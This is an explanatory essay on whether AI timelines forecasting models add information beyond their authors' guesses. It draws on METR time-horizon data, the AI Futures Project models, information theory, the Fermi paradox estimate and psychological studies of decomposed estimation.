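# Do AI forecasting models add information beyond their subjective inputs?

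## The models and the charge that they repackage guesses

An AI forecasting model is a set of equations that turns stated inputs into a forecast about artificial intelligence, usually a date or a probability distribution over dates. Timelines models forecast when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and takeoff models forecast how fast it will improve after that, once AI does much of AI research.

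These models all combine measurements with subjective inputs, which are numbers, weights or whole equations that the author chose by judgement because no data settled them. Critics therefore charge that the models only repackage guesses. Defenders think people forecast better when they write their guesses down, split them into parts and compute what they jointly imply than when they forecast unaided. The answer probably varies from model to model, and a very small model is enough to show what the two sides disagree about.

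### A model with three inputs

Suppose a forecaster wants the date when AI will be able to do a certain kind of work. Three numbers are enough: the ability that the work requires, the ability AI has now, and the time that ability takes to double. Then

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(ability needed ÷ ability now)

where the logarithm counts the doublings still to come.

The most common unit of AI ability is the time horizon, which Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, normally 50%. Their organisation, the evaluator METR, pays professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, fits a curve that links the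 agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a computer can check whether the agent succeeded. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that most real jobs are messier. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster than a human.

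The latest figures come from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, who in November 2026 put public models' horizons at up to 27 hours and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Suppose the toy model is used to forecast when AI will be able to do all the coding at an AI laboratory. Nobody can measure the horizon this requires until it happens, so the toy model uses one working year, or 2,000 hours. Getting from 27 hours to 2,000 takes 6.2 doublings, or 22 months at 3.6 months each, which gives a date around the start of October 2028.

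The one-year figure is a guess, but serious forecasters make the same kind of guess. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, had been using three years. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he cut that to one year based on his impressions of a single new model.

Judgement gets into the measured inputs too. AI agents now succeed at most of METR's older tasks, so the results depend more on how the analyst handles the data. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction of one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation tried, while a systematic error in the human completion times could shift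 the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Here is what errors of various sizes do to the toy's date:

| Input | Value | Basis | Alternative | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability now | 27 hours | METR's measurement | 2.3 times shorter | 4 months later |
| Doubling time | 3.6 months | METR's trend, plus a guess that it continues | 7 months, roughly the pace of 2019–2025 | 21 months later |
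| Ability needed | 2,000 hours | Guess | 6,000 hours | 6 months later |

The starting point could be wrong by much more if the benchmark is a poor measure of ability on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the two companies. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. If the toy model's 27 hours were too high by a factor of 33, its date would be 18 months later, and later still if Naam is also right that ability on real work is growing more slowly.

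The equation is a subjective input as well. It holds the doubling time constant for two years, and the forecaster chose it.

### Distributions and effective compute

Most forecasters give a probability distribution rather than a single date, and the outcome is as likely to fall above the distribution's median as below it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, predicted what the longest measured time horizon would be at the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her median to 24 because the recent pace might have been faster. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40. By March she thought the forecast was much too conservative, because of a model with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66).

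In the toy model, a forecaster unsure of the ability needed might put 80% on the range from one working month to twelve working years, with a median of one working year and 10% on each side of the range. A longer requirement always means a later date, so each percentile of the requirement gives the same percentile of the date. The forecast therefore has a 10% chance of a date before September 2027 and a 10% chance of one after October 2029. This direct conversion doesn't work when all three inputs are uncertain, so modellers use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each input from its distribution, calculates the date, and repeats this thousands of times. The forecast is the distribution of those dates. The repeated runs add no evidence, so if the forecaster's ranges were too narrow, the forecast will usually be too narrow as well.

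Larger models also project progress from effective compute rather than calendar time. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. A laboratory that uses four times the computation, with algorithms that need a third as much for the same result, has twelve times the effective compute. The modeller can then let growth slow when chips or investment run short, or speed up when AI takes over some of the research. But somebody has to decide what counts as "the same result", so effective compute depends on a prior choice of how to measure ability, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

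### The published models

Most of the argument is about five models. The dates for the first three come from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the post that launched the fifth.

- Biological Anchors (2020), by Cotra, starts from the computation it would take to train something like a human brain, allows for better algorithms, and finds when that much effective compute will exist. Her median was 2050, for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution.
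- Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2023) sets the requirement in the same way but adds feedback: AI gradually takes over the tasks that make up AI research, which brings the date forward. Davidson's own settings gave 2040.
- GATE (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, follows the same approach, and its median parameters give 2034.
- The AI 2027 timelines forecast (2025) accompanied a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*. One of its methods extends METR's trend to a Superhuman Coder, an AI that codes much faster and more cheaply than the best humans. The medians were 2027 to 2028.
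- The AI Futures Model (December 2025 onward) replaced it. It covers both timelines and takeoff, from an Automated Coder, which does all of a laboratory's coding, to a Superhuman AI Researcher, which does all of its AI research, and beyond. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect the second milestone in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead also published a simplified model with the same structure as the toy model, and they were unusually open about where each number came from. The model uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. Uplift minus one is what doubles, since an uplift of one means no help. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from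 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

Each of the three numbers rests partly on judgment. Kokotajlo set present uplift at 2. He had a METR study that found 1.04 to 1.2 (which METR thought too low), a survey of Anthropic employees that averaged 4, and a private estimate of 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole. With his other two numbers fixed, an uplift of 4 would have given a forecast of September 2027, and 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, would have given spring 2030. The surveys implied a doubling time of about three and a half months, but he chose five, partly in deference to colleagues who felt progress was slower. The figure of 20 is the full model's 32, reduced because AI can do coding tasks less efficiently than humans. Lifland and colleagues say they may have been "subconsciously biased" towards their existing views when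 they chose parameters. They tried not to look at results beforehand, though Lifland had seen the simple model's output before setting his own uplift numbers.

### What the models are for

A commenter made the bluntest version of the charge in forum arguments over AI 2027, after the blogger titotal criticised the forecast's faster-than-exponential growth curve. The commenter wrote that an author who picks the type of curve, finds the answer very sensitive to small changes in its parameters, and then chooses parameters that feel right might as well draw the graph by hand. The commenter allowed that the intuitions of people with a good forecasting record count for something, but thought them a different kind of evidence from the extension of a well-supported trend. On this view, a reader who studies the model learns what its authors believe, which may be worth knowing, but the equations should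 not give those beliefs more weight.

Some people sympathetic to AI 2027 made the same concession more readily. They saw the timelines model as a sanity check. In their view, its authors had a picture of AI development that was far too detailed for a few equations, and the model tested whether that picture conflicted with known trends. Kokotajlo thought this understated the value of the modelling, which, along with new evidence, had moved his median from 2027 to 2028. Passing such a check also means little unless the author fixed some of the modelling choices in advance, because an author who is free to choose both the curve and its parameters can nearly always find a combination that passes.

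The AI Futures Project states openly that only some of its model's parameter values rest on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". It argues that forecasters have to weigh many considerations anyway, and that a model lets them do so "transparently and explicitly, as opposed to implicitly and all in our head". On this view, even a "least bad" model is worth having if it lets others see the reasoning. Kokotajlo writes that he does not trust the model much even for timelines, but that there is no other single method he trusts more. Each author also publishes an all-things-considered forecast that adjusts the model's result by judgement, so judgement affects both the inputs and the final forecast. In December 2025, for example, Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data.

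The modelling changed its authors' minds, which is the best evidence that it did more than restate their beliefs. The AI Futures Project reports that improvements to the model between April and December 2025 moved its median date for full coding automation three to five years later, and changed the authors' views more than the new data from those months did. If the model had only returned its authors' beliefs, correcting its equations should not have changed those beliefs. The corrections also count against the April version, because its date rested partly on errors.

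Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who writes about AI, takes a position in between: the model is weak evidence for a date but a useful frame for updating. That seems a reasonable starting point, and it means that "does the model add information?" is too coarse a question. In the strict sense the answer is no, because the inputs and the equation already fix the output. People rarely know everything that their inputs fix, however, and a model can be useful in several ways that do not depend on one another. For any particular model a reader can ask:

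1. Does the calculation show its author something unforeseen? Tripling the horizon that the work requires sounds like a large concession, yet it costs the toy less than six months.
2. Does splitting the question improve the judgements that go in? Someone with no useful view on the date of full coding automation may still have a decent one on how fast horizons double.
3. Does it expose beliefs that cannot all be true? A person who accepts 27 hours today and a requirement of one year, but expects automation in 2035, must also believe in an average doubling time of nearly 16 months.
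4. Does it rank the inputs, so that effort goes to the ones that matter? In the toy, the doubling time deserves more attention than the present horizon.
5. Does it respond to evidence, by an amount that the author cannot choose afterwards? Less than three months before METR published an estimate implying that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance to so large an effect, and Lifland and colleagues went looking for what they had got wrong.
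6. Does it beat unaided judgement? Nobody can yet check this for milestones that still lie ahead, so the evidence has to come from older forecasts and from research on how people estimate.

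## What a calculation can tell its own author

The charge that a model only repackages guesses has a mathematical version, which is harder to answer than the complaint that the author might as well draw the graph by hand. It relies on a theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality:

I(Y; f(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

Here Y is what the forecaster wants to know, such as the date when AI does all of a laboratory's coding. X is everything that goes into the model, including the measurements, the guesses and the author's choice of equation. The function f is the calculation, and f(X) is its output. The letter I stands for mutual information, which is how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another on average. The formula means that a calculation's output contains at most as much information about the world as its inputs.

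Suppose the question is only whether full coding automation comes before 2029, and the chances start out even, which is one bit of uncertainty. Suppose also that someone who made the best possible use of the inputs would give 80% to one answer or the other. An 80% forecast leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the inputs carry 0.28 bits of information, and no equation applied to them can yield forecasts that come true 90% of the time. An equation can easily do worse than 80%, because most calculations discard some information. The toy model gives October 2028 for many combinations of doubling time and required ability, and a reader who sees only the date can't tell which combination produced it.

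Monte Carlo simulation doesn't change this, because its random numbers are unrelated to AI and so carry no information about it. The philosophers of science Beisbart and Norton (2012) point out in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments* that a modeller can replace a Geiger counter with a roulette wheel or a few lines of code as the source of random numbers, without any real effect on the result. In one example, they estimate π/4 (0.785398) by averaging a function over random points. One run with 100 points gives 0.816, and the same run continued to 10,000 gives 0.785052. More draws only bring the estimate closer to what the premises imply.

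The argument still largely holds even though mutual information is an average over many possible cases and full coding automation will arrive only once. The *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) prove a counterpart for single objects: no deterministic procedure can raise the information that one object holds about another by more than a constant, and a randomised procedure can do so only with negligible probability.

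The theorem is correct, but it isn't enough to support the critics' case. X includes any measurements used as inputs, so the output need not consist of guesses. A forecaster who guesses without a model still has to process information mentally, so the same inequality limits the direct guess. Information theory alone doesn't determine which process loses less of what the forecaster knows.

### Logical non-omniscience

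Mutual information measures what someone with unlimited time who made no mistakes could learn from the inputs. Such a person already knows f(X) if they know X and f, so they learn nothing from computing it. Real people don't know everything their beliefs imply, which philosophers call logical non-omniscience, so they can learn something from a calculation.

The philosopher Ian Hacking raised the problem in 1967, in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*. In the usual theory of personal probability, a rational person's degrees of belief must be consistent with every mathematical truth. Someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit to comply, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Giving each of the ten digits a 10% chance instead violates the theory, though it is hard to see what is wrong with betting that way.

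Scientists also learn from mathematics in a way that standard Bayesian theory rules out, as Garber (1983) argued in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*. In 1915 Einstein supported his new theory of gravity with an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. A perfect reasoner would have taken account of the anomaly as soon as the theory appeared, so it could not have raised their confidence later, yet it raised Einstein's. Garber's explanation is that Einstein learned a new mathematical fact, that his equations implied the anomaly, and this changed his belief about the physical world.

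Philosophers still disagree about how to fit such learning into probability theory. Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that Garber's repair fails and that the classical theory can solve the puzzle about old evidence without it. Whoever is right, Einstein needed to do the calculation.

Computer scientists have since developed measures of information that account for the observer's limits. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) start from the set of prediction methods an observer can use and measure how much access to X improves the best prediction from that set. If the observer can use every possible method, this improvement equals mutual information and the inequality holds, but for a limited observer the inequality can fail. In their example, an observer with unlimited computation learns as much from an encrypted message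 as from the plain text, because they could decrypt it themselves. A person who can only read ordinary language learns almost nothing from the encrypted version and a great deal once a computer has decrypted it.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point with AlphaZero, a game-playing program that reached superhuman strength without learning from human games. Its developers supplied the rules and a learning procedure, both simple to describe. By classical measures of information, the program learned almost nothing, which Finzi and colleagues take as a sign that those measures are incomplete.

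How much forecasters learn from their own model depends on how well they could work out its result without it. Most people can multiply 6.2 doublings by 3.6 months, so they learn very little from the toy model. Hardly anyone can work out in their head what happens when AI speeds up AI research while the supply of chips slows it down, so forecasters can learn more from building a takeoff model.

In such a case, the author learns the conclusion of an argument. Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, treats each run of a simulation as an argument in which the equations and starting values are the premises, the output is the conclusion, and the computer carries out the steps. One of his examples is a pendulum that somebody keeps pushing while friction slows it down. The equation of motion takes one line, but for some settings nobody can solve it on paper. A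 computer can still follow the pendulum through thousands of short time steps, each of them trivial. Beisbart argues that the conclusion can be new to the scientist even though the premises already entailed it, because people do not automatically know what follows from their knowledge. It is new at least in the sense that the scientist did not believe it before.

Some philosophers think that treating a simulation as an argument leaves something out. *Why computer simulations are not inferences* accepts that simulations respect the logic of valid arguments, but holds that scientists use and learn from them differently, and classes them as "surrogate experiments". The disagreement matters little for a timelines model, because running the program doesn't involve observing an AI laboratory. Treating the forecast as an argument also lets a reader check separately whether the premises are true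 and whether the conclusion follows.

### The empty galaxy

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why nobody has seen a sign of other civilisations in a galaxy with so many stars. The silence looks paradoxical because of how researchers estimate the number of civilisations. They multiply the number of available sites by several factors, such as the share of habitable planets on which life begins, and nearly always use a single best guess for each factor. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) uses a toy case to show how these single guesses affect the result.

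Nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises at any one star. The researcher knows only that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2, thinks every value in that range equally likely, and sees no connection between the factors. The best guess for each is therefore 0.1, and nine of them multiply to one in a billion. With 100 billion stars the expected number of civilisations is 100. The chance that every star fails is

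(1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10¹¹) ≈ e⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴

which makes an empty galaxy all but impossible.

A computer can draw each of the nine factors at random from its range, multiply them, calculate the chance of an empty galaxy, and repeat. The average chance over these draws is 21.45%. Sandberg and colleagues report the two figures in the last row below, and the other rows follow from the same assumptions.

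| | Best guesses | Whole distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of civilisations, average | 100 | 100 |
| Expected number of civilisations, median | 100 | about 9 |
| Chance that the expected number is below 1 | 0 | about 25% |
| Chance of an empty galaxy | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 21.45% |

The averages agree because the average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages. But a few draws with thousands of civilisations raise the average, and fewer than one draw in five reaches 100. The galaxy can also be empty without any extreme values. If all nine factors are 0.055, which is well inside the range, the expected number of civilisations is below one half.

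Both calculations are consistent with the data-processing inequality. The best-guess version discarded information by replacing each range with its midpoint. The other version added no information to the ranges, but anyone who believed the ranges and had only multiplied their midpoints would have learned something very surprising from it.

Sandberg and colleagues then examined the published literature, where estimates of the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy range from 0.0003 to 100 million and 64% exceed 100. They collected the values that researchers had proposed for each factor, picked one per factor at random, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. The median was 100, but 30% of the combinations gave less than one civilisation per galaxy. Recombining the field's existing guesses therefore implied roughly a one in three chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy.

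Researchers disagree about which obstacles belong under "habitable planet" and which under "life begins", as the paper notes, so a random mixture of their numbers will sometimes count an obstacle twice and sometimes leave it out. The paper's second estimate avoids this problem by using its authors' own ranges, but it depends more on judgement. It gives a 52% chance that the expected number is below one. Most of that result comes from the rate at which life begins, for which they chose a distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. A critic could say that this choice built the empty galaxy into the estimate.

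They chose the width of the range themselves, but it is a claim about chemistry that other people can dispute, and the result doesn't depend on the range's exact centre. Raising the median rate ten-billion-fold makes little difference. Setting every other factor to the most optimistic value in the literature still leaves a 41% chance that we are alone. Anyone who still finds the silence puzzling now has to defend a much narrower range for the origin of life, which few people would have seen as the main point of dispute before the calculation.

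The effect grows with the number of factors and the width of their ranges, so it is much smaller in a timelines model with three inputs, each known to within a factor of ten.

### Errors in the premises, the code and the choice of inputs

Errors in the premises of a valid derivation carry through to its conclusion. The arithmetic in the best-guess calculation for the galaxy is correct, but the answer is absurdly confident because the premises treat nine unknown factors as if they were known with certainty. Using ranges that are too narrow is a milder version of the same error.

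Computers also make the derivation less certain. Beisbart notes that a machine asked to add 10¹⁰ and 10⁻¹⁰ may return 10¹⁰, so strictly the scientist may conclude only that the output is approximately right. Rounding rarely matters in a forecasting model, but coding mistakes do. If the toy model's code used a natural logarithm instead of a base-2 logarithm, the wait would be 15.5 months instead of 22, and the date would move from October 2028 to March 2028, which doesn't look wrong. The faulty program still obeys the data-processing inequality, but this only limits how much an output can inform a reader who knows exactly how it was produced. A reader who mistakes the output for the result of the intended calculation ends up with a false belief that none of the inputs supported. Beisbart (2017) therefore adds to his earlier account that a person can gain knowledge from a simulation only if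 they also have reasons to believe that the computer carried out the right inference. For a published model, those reasons might be open code, a second implementation by somebody else, or a test on a case with a known answer.

A third problem arises when the author adjusts the inputs until the answer looks right. Garber describes the equivalent in science. A hypothesis built to account for a known fact earns no extra credibility from accounting for it, because its inventor knew that it would. Suppose a forecaster already believes the date will be December 2030. With 27 hours today and a requirement of one working year, a doubling time of 7.7 months produces that date. The figure is easy to defend because it is close to the pace of 2019–2025. But if the forecaster chose it to get that date, the output only repeats the earlier belief, and a reader can't tell this from the input.

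Working backwards from a date is harmless when the author is open about it, but misleading when the author presents the date as a finding. The same forecaster could keep the doubling time at 3.6 months and calculate the requirement that gives December 2030. That requirement is about 139 working years, and deciding whether it is credible may well teach the forecaster something.

### When to reject an input

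Authors can't promise to accept whatever result their model gives, though. If a valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one premise is false, and the conclusion is sometimes easier to check than the premises. Someone who thinks that an AI with a 20-hour horizon could do all of a laboratory's coding will get a date in October 2026 from the toy model. People still did some of that coding in December 2026, so either the 20-hour assumption or the model's equation is wrong.

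Most unwelcome outputs are less clear-cut. The forecaster finds that the inputs imply one date while other considerations favour another, and logic requires only that the forecaster revise something. Garber found the same problem in one attempt to formalise logical learning, where the demand for consistency gives "very little guidance" about which beliefs to revise, or in which direction.

How uncertain each belief was at the start is a better guide to which one to revise. In the galaxy model, the absence of visible aliens counts against every combination of factors that would produce many civilisations. When Sandberg and colleagues updated on that absence, nearly all of the change was in the factor they knew least about, the share of planets with life. Its median fell by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on which kind of absence they considered. The median lifetime of a civilisation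 fell by at most about half, and the well-measured astronomical factors hardly changed.

The same thing happens on a small scale in the toy model. Suppose a forecaster's inputs give October 2028, but the forecaster has separate reasons to expect December 2029, perhaps from watching laboratories automate other work. The requirement is as uncertain as before, with an 80% range from one working month to twelve working years, and the doubling time is uncertain by about half a month either way. If the forecaster trusts the separate reasons as much as the model, Bayes' rule puts the date roughly halfway between, in spring 2029. The estimated requirement rises from one working year to about 3.3, while the estimated doubling time rises only from 3.6 months to 3.7.

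This depends on the reasons being separate. If December 2029 is a gut feeling from reading about the same trends, using it to correct the inputs counts those trends twice. Discomfort with an output is a good reason to recheck the code and the weakest input, but a forecaster who only rechecks uncomfortable outputs will find only the mistakes that move the date away from the one they expected. It is fairer to check just as carefully when the model gives the expected date.

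### Writing the guess down first

The simplest protection is a dated record. Before running the model, the author writes down a direct forecast with a range, then the equation and every input, with a sentence on where each input came from. The author keeps the output of the first run, whatever it is. Later changes are fine as long as the author records the reason for each one and how far it moved the predicted date.

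The forecaster in the last example would have written down a direct guess of December 2029, then chosen the three inputs and calculated October 2028. The 14-month gap is a fair measure of how much information the calculation added. If the two dates had matched, either the forecaster already saw what the inputs implied or the direct guess had influenced the choice of inputs. With only three inputs, such influence can easily happen, because anyone can do the sum in advance. Taking inputs from published measurements where they exist helps prevent this, as does having one person choose the inputs and another make the direct guess.

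Published forecasts seldom come with such a record. Lifland saw the simple model's output before setting his uplift numbers, which readers know only because he and his colleagues disclosed it. An author's surprise, such as Kokotajlo's when three methods agreed, is stronger evidence if the author wrote down their expectations before the run. Without such a note, readers have little reason to treat a model's agreement with its author's earlier views as support for those views.

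## Breaking the forecast into parts

Someone who writes down a direct guess and then runs a model has two answers and needs a way to choose between them. The usual argument for the model's answer is that the forecaster estimated the parts and combined them instead of guessing the whole, a method called decomposition. Psychologists have tested decomposition since the 1970s, mostly on questions whose answers can be looked up in an almanac. It sometimes cut errors enormously and sometimes made them several times larger, depending mostly on how much better people knew the parts than the whole.

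### How errors combine

Take a quantity that is the product of three others. For products it is convenient to measure errors in powers of ten, so a guess ten times too high has an error of 1, and a guess of half the true value has an error of −0.3. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the error of the product is the sum of the errors of the parts. If those errors have nothing to do with one another, their variances (squared standard deviations) add up too. More generally, for n parts that each have a standard deviation of σ, with a correlation of ρ between the errors of any two,

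standard deviation of the result = σ × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

Suppose direct guesses of the whole have a standard deviation of 1.0, which means that about one guess in three misses by more than a factor of ten. Three parts can then do better or worse:

| Method | Error of each part | Correlation | Error of the result | About one estimate in three misses by more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct guess | – | – | 1.0 | 10 times |
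| Three parts | 0.4 | 0 | 0.69 | 5 times |
| Three parts | 0.7 | 0 | 1.21 | 16 times |
| Three parts | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 10 times |

Suppose a direct guess has an error of one order of magnitude. Splitting it into three independent, equally uncertain parts improves the estimate only if each part's error is below 0.58 orders of magnitude. With ten parts, each error must be below 0.32, or about a factor of two. Adding detail to a model therefore helps only if people know the new parts distinctly better than the quantity being split.

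The last row is the worrying one for AI forecasts. A forecaster impressed by recent models will tend to choose both a short doubling time and a low requirement, and if that impression is wrong, both errors make the forecast date too early. Even small shared errors compound when the parts are multiplied. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) gives the example of two parts that are each 20% too high, which makes their product 44% too high.

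The direct guess can be worth keeping even when the estimate built from parts is more accurate. If its errors are unrelated to those of the three-part estimate in the table's second row, the average of the two (in powers of ten) has an error of 0.61, lower than either alone. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average has an error of 0.74, and the three-part estimate is more accurate on its own.

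Forecasters also split probabilities by scenario. The chance of full coding automation by some date is the average of its chance if chip supplies keep growing and its chance if they don't, weighted by how likely each scenario is. Averaging reduces random errors. If the two scenarios are equally likely and each conditional chance has an independent error of 10 percentage points, the result is off by about 7 points. But the forecaster also has to guess the weights. If the weight is off by 10 points too, and the conditional chances are 80% and 20%, the error rises to about 9 points.

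Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, derived a formula that calculates the random error of a decomposed probability from the characteristics of its components. An analyst can then compare that error with the error of a direct judgement. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports two experiments on this kind of decomposition, in which graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions. The decomposed answers were more accurate than direct ones, and more consistent when the students took the questionnaire again. Combining the conditional probabilities evened out random errors and made the answers less extreme.

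### Film, tobacco and postcards

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) ran the first experiment designed to compare the two methods, a small study reported in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*. They randomly split 151 students at the Wharton School into two halves. One half answered up to five questions directly, such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. The other half answered sub-questions written by two of the researchers and another professor. For the film question, the sub-questions covered the population, family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those cameras that were Polaroids, the number of packs each owner used and the share of packs that were colour film.

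The error measure divides the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller, so 1 is perfect and 10 means the estimate was off by a factor of ten in either direction. Decomposition did significantly better than direct guessing in nine of 13 comparisons and worse in one. It made almost no difference to estimates of the number of American families, which students could already guess to within about 40%. For US tobacco production, 64% of direct guesses were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of decomposed estimates.

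The hardest question was how many postcards Philadelphia's high-school students had sent to a radio station's contest. Decomposition reduced the median error from 831 to 148 in one group and from 351 to 185 in another, a large improvement, but the estimates were still useless. The true figure was 66.5 million. MacGregor and Armstrong later admitted that the 1975 article had misprinted it as 66.5 billion, and that other papers had repeated the misprint without anybody questioning it.

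MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988), in *Structuring Knowledge Retrieval*, asked five groups 16 questions, such as how many people American hospitals employ, and gave each group a different amount of help. The first group received a complete list of parts and the rule for combining them. The second received the parts without the rule. The third had to list relevant factors and estimate each one, the fourth only had to list them, and the fifth had no help. Accuracy and agreement between participants generally improved with more structure.

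But the experimenters had supplied the decomposition, which real forecasters have to devise themselves. In a very small test by Armstrong and colleagues, eleven students who split two problems themselves did worse on both than eleven who received a ready-made split, though the difference was not significant. Training seems to help. In *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989) taught people to build complete and useful decompositions for checking an estimate. They also found that one wrong fact in a decomposition could seriously bias the conclusion.

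### When splitting does harm

MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that the early results were good because the questions had very large answers, for which most people have no intuition. They sorted the 1988 questions and found that decomposition reduced the typical error from 99 to 3.0 on six with large answers and wide disagreement, but increased it from 1.8 to 2.3 on five with smaller answers and little disagreement.

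They then ran a new experiment with 280 people who had answered advertisements in a University of Oregon newspaper. The errors below are averages (geometric means) of the same ratio.

| Question | True answer | Error, direct | Error, from parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin | 3.71 inches | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
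| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

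MacGregor and Armstrong report "approximately a 20-fold improvement" for the six large answers, but they got this figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios gives a median improvement of about fourfold. One of the biggest gains was for the area of the US, which counts as a large answer only because they loosened the definition from more than seven digits to at least seven after reanalysing the older studies. Without that question, the median improvement is 1.7-fold. The average error of 1.9 for car accidents also looks too low, since the spread of answers they report implies at least 2.5. Decomposition still helped on five of the six large answers, but the typical gain was much smaller than 20-fold.

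The question about Argentine immigrants shows how decomposition can fail. People disagreed as much about each part as about the whole, so splitting the question didn't help, and the errors compounded. The typical participant got the population of the United States wrong by a factor of two. MacGregor and Armstrong mention that Henrion, Fischer and Mullin gave participants the population in their 1993 study of decomposition. Those participants found the parts easier than the whole. A modeller should also use the published value for any part that has one.

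MacGregor and Armstrong propose a low-effort test that a forecasting team could copy. Several people estimate the quantity both directly and by breaking it into parts, and if the direct answers agree more closely than the decomposed ones, the team uses the direct answers. Choosing the method with the smaller spread would have given the more accurate one on nine of their ten questions, though the same data suggested the test. It failed on the question about car accidents, where three quarters of the direct guesses were below about 1.5 million, so people agreed fairly well on a number that was far too low. Forecasters who all read the same commentary about AI could easily agree on a wrong date in the same way.

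Decomposition did little to reduce overconfidence. People who guessed directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but only 11% were. Those who worked from parts expected 33%, and 9% were. A forecaster who needs a distribution over dates therefore can't rely on decomposition to make the range wide enough.

### Missing branches

Every list of parts leaves something out, and people are bad at allowing for what is missing. The standard demonstration is a 1978 experiment that Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). They showed college students a fault tree, a diagram that divided the reasons a car won't start into branches, and the students estimated what share of failures came from each branch.

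The full tree had six named branches and one for all other problems. Students gave this "other" branch 7.8%. A second group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. The first group had given those three branches 39%, so "other" should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14%. When the battery, fuel and engine branches were missing instead, "other" should have been 61.1% but was 22.7%. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did only slightly better, giving "other" 21.5% when the full tree implied 44.1%.

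Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found that the main reason is availability, meaning that people don't think of causes that the tree doesn't show. Ambiguity about which branch a cause belongs to made the problem worse. We can't tell from either experiment which tree gave the most accurate shares, because nobody compared the answers with repair records. But both show that the person who draws the tree strongly influences the estimate, even when experts are the ones estimating.

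In a timelines model, the equivalent is everything that could delay AI but has no parameter, such as a war over chip factories or a training method that stops working. Lifland tried to estimate this "other" branch by judgement, adjusting for unknown mistakes and data shortages. The mechanics' estimate of "other" was about half what it should have been, and the students' about a third, so such allowances are probably too small on average. But a model may also have no parameter for things that would speed AI up, such as a sudden improvement in algorithms.

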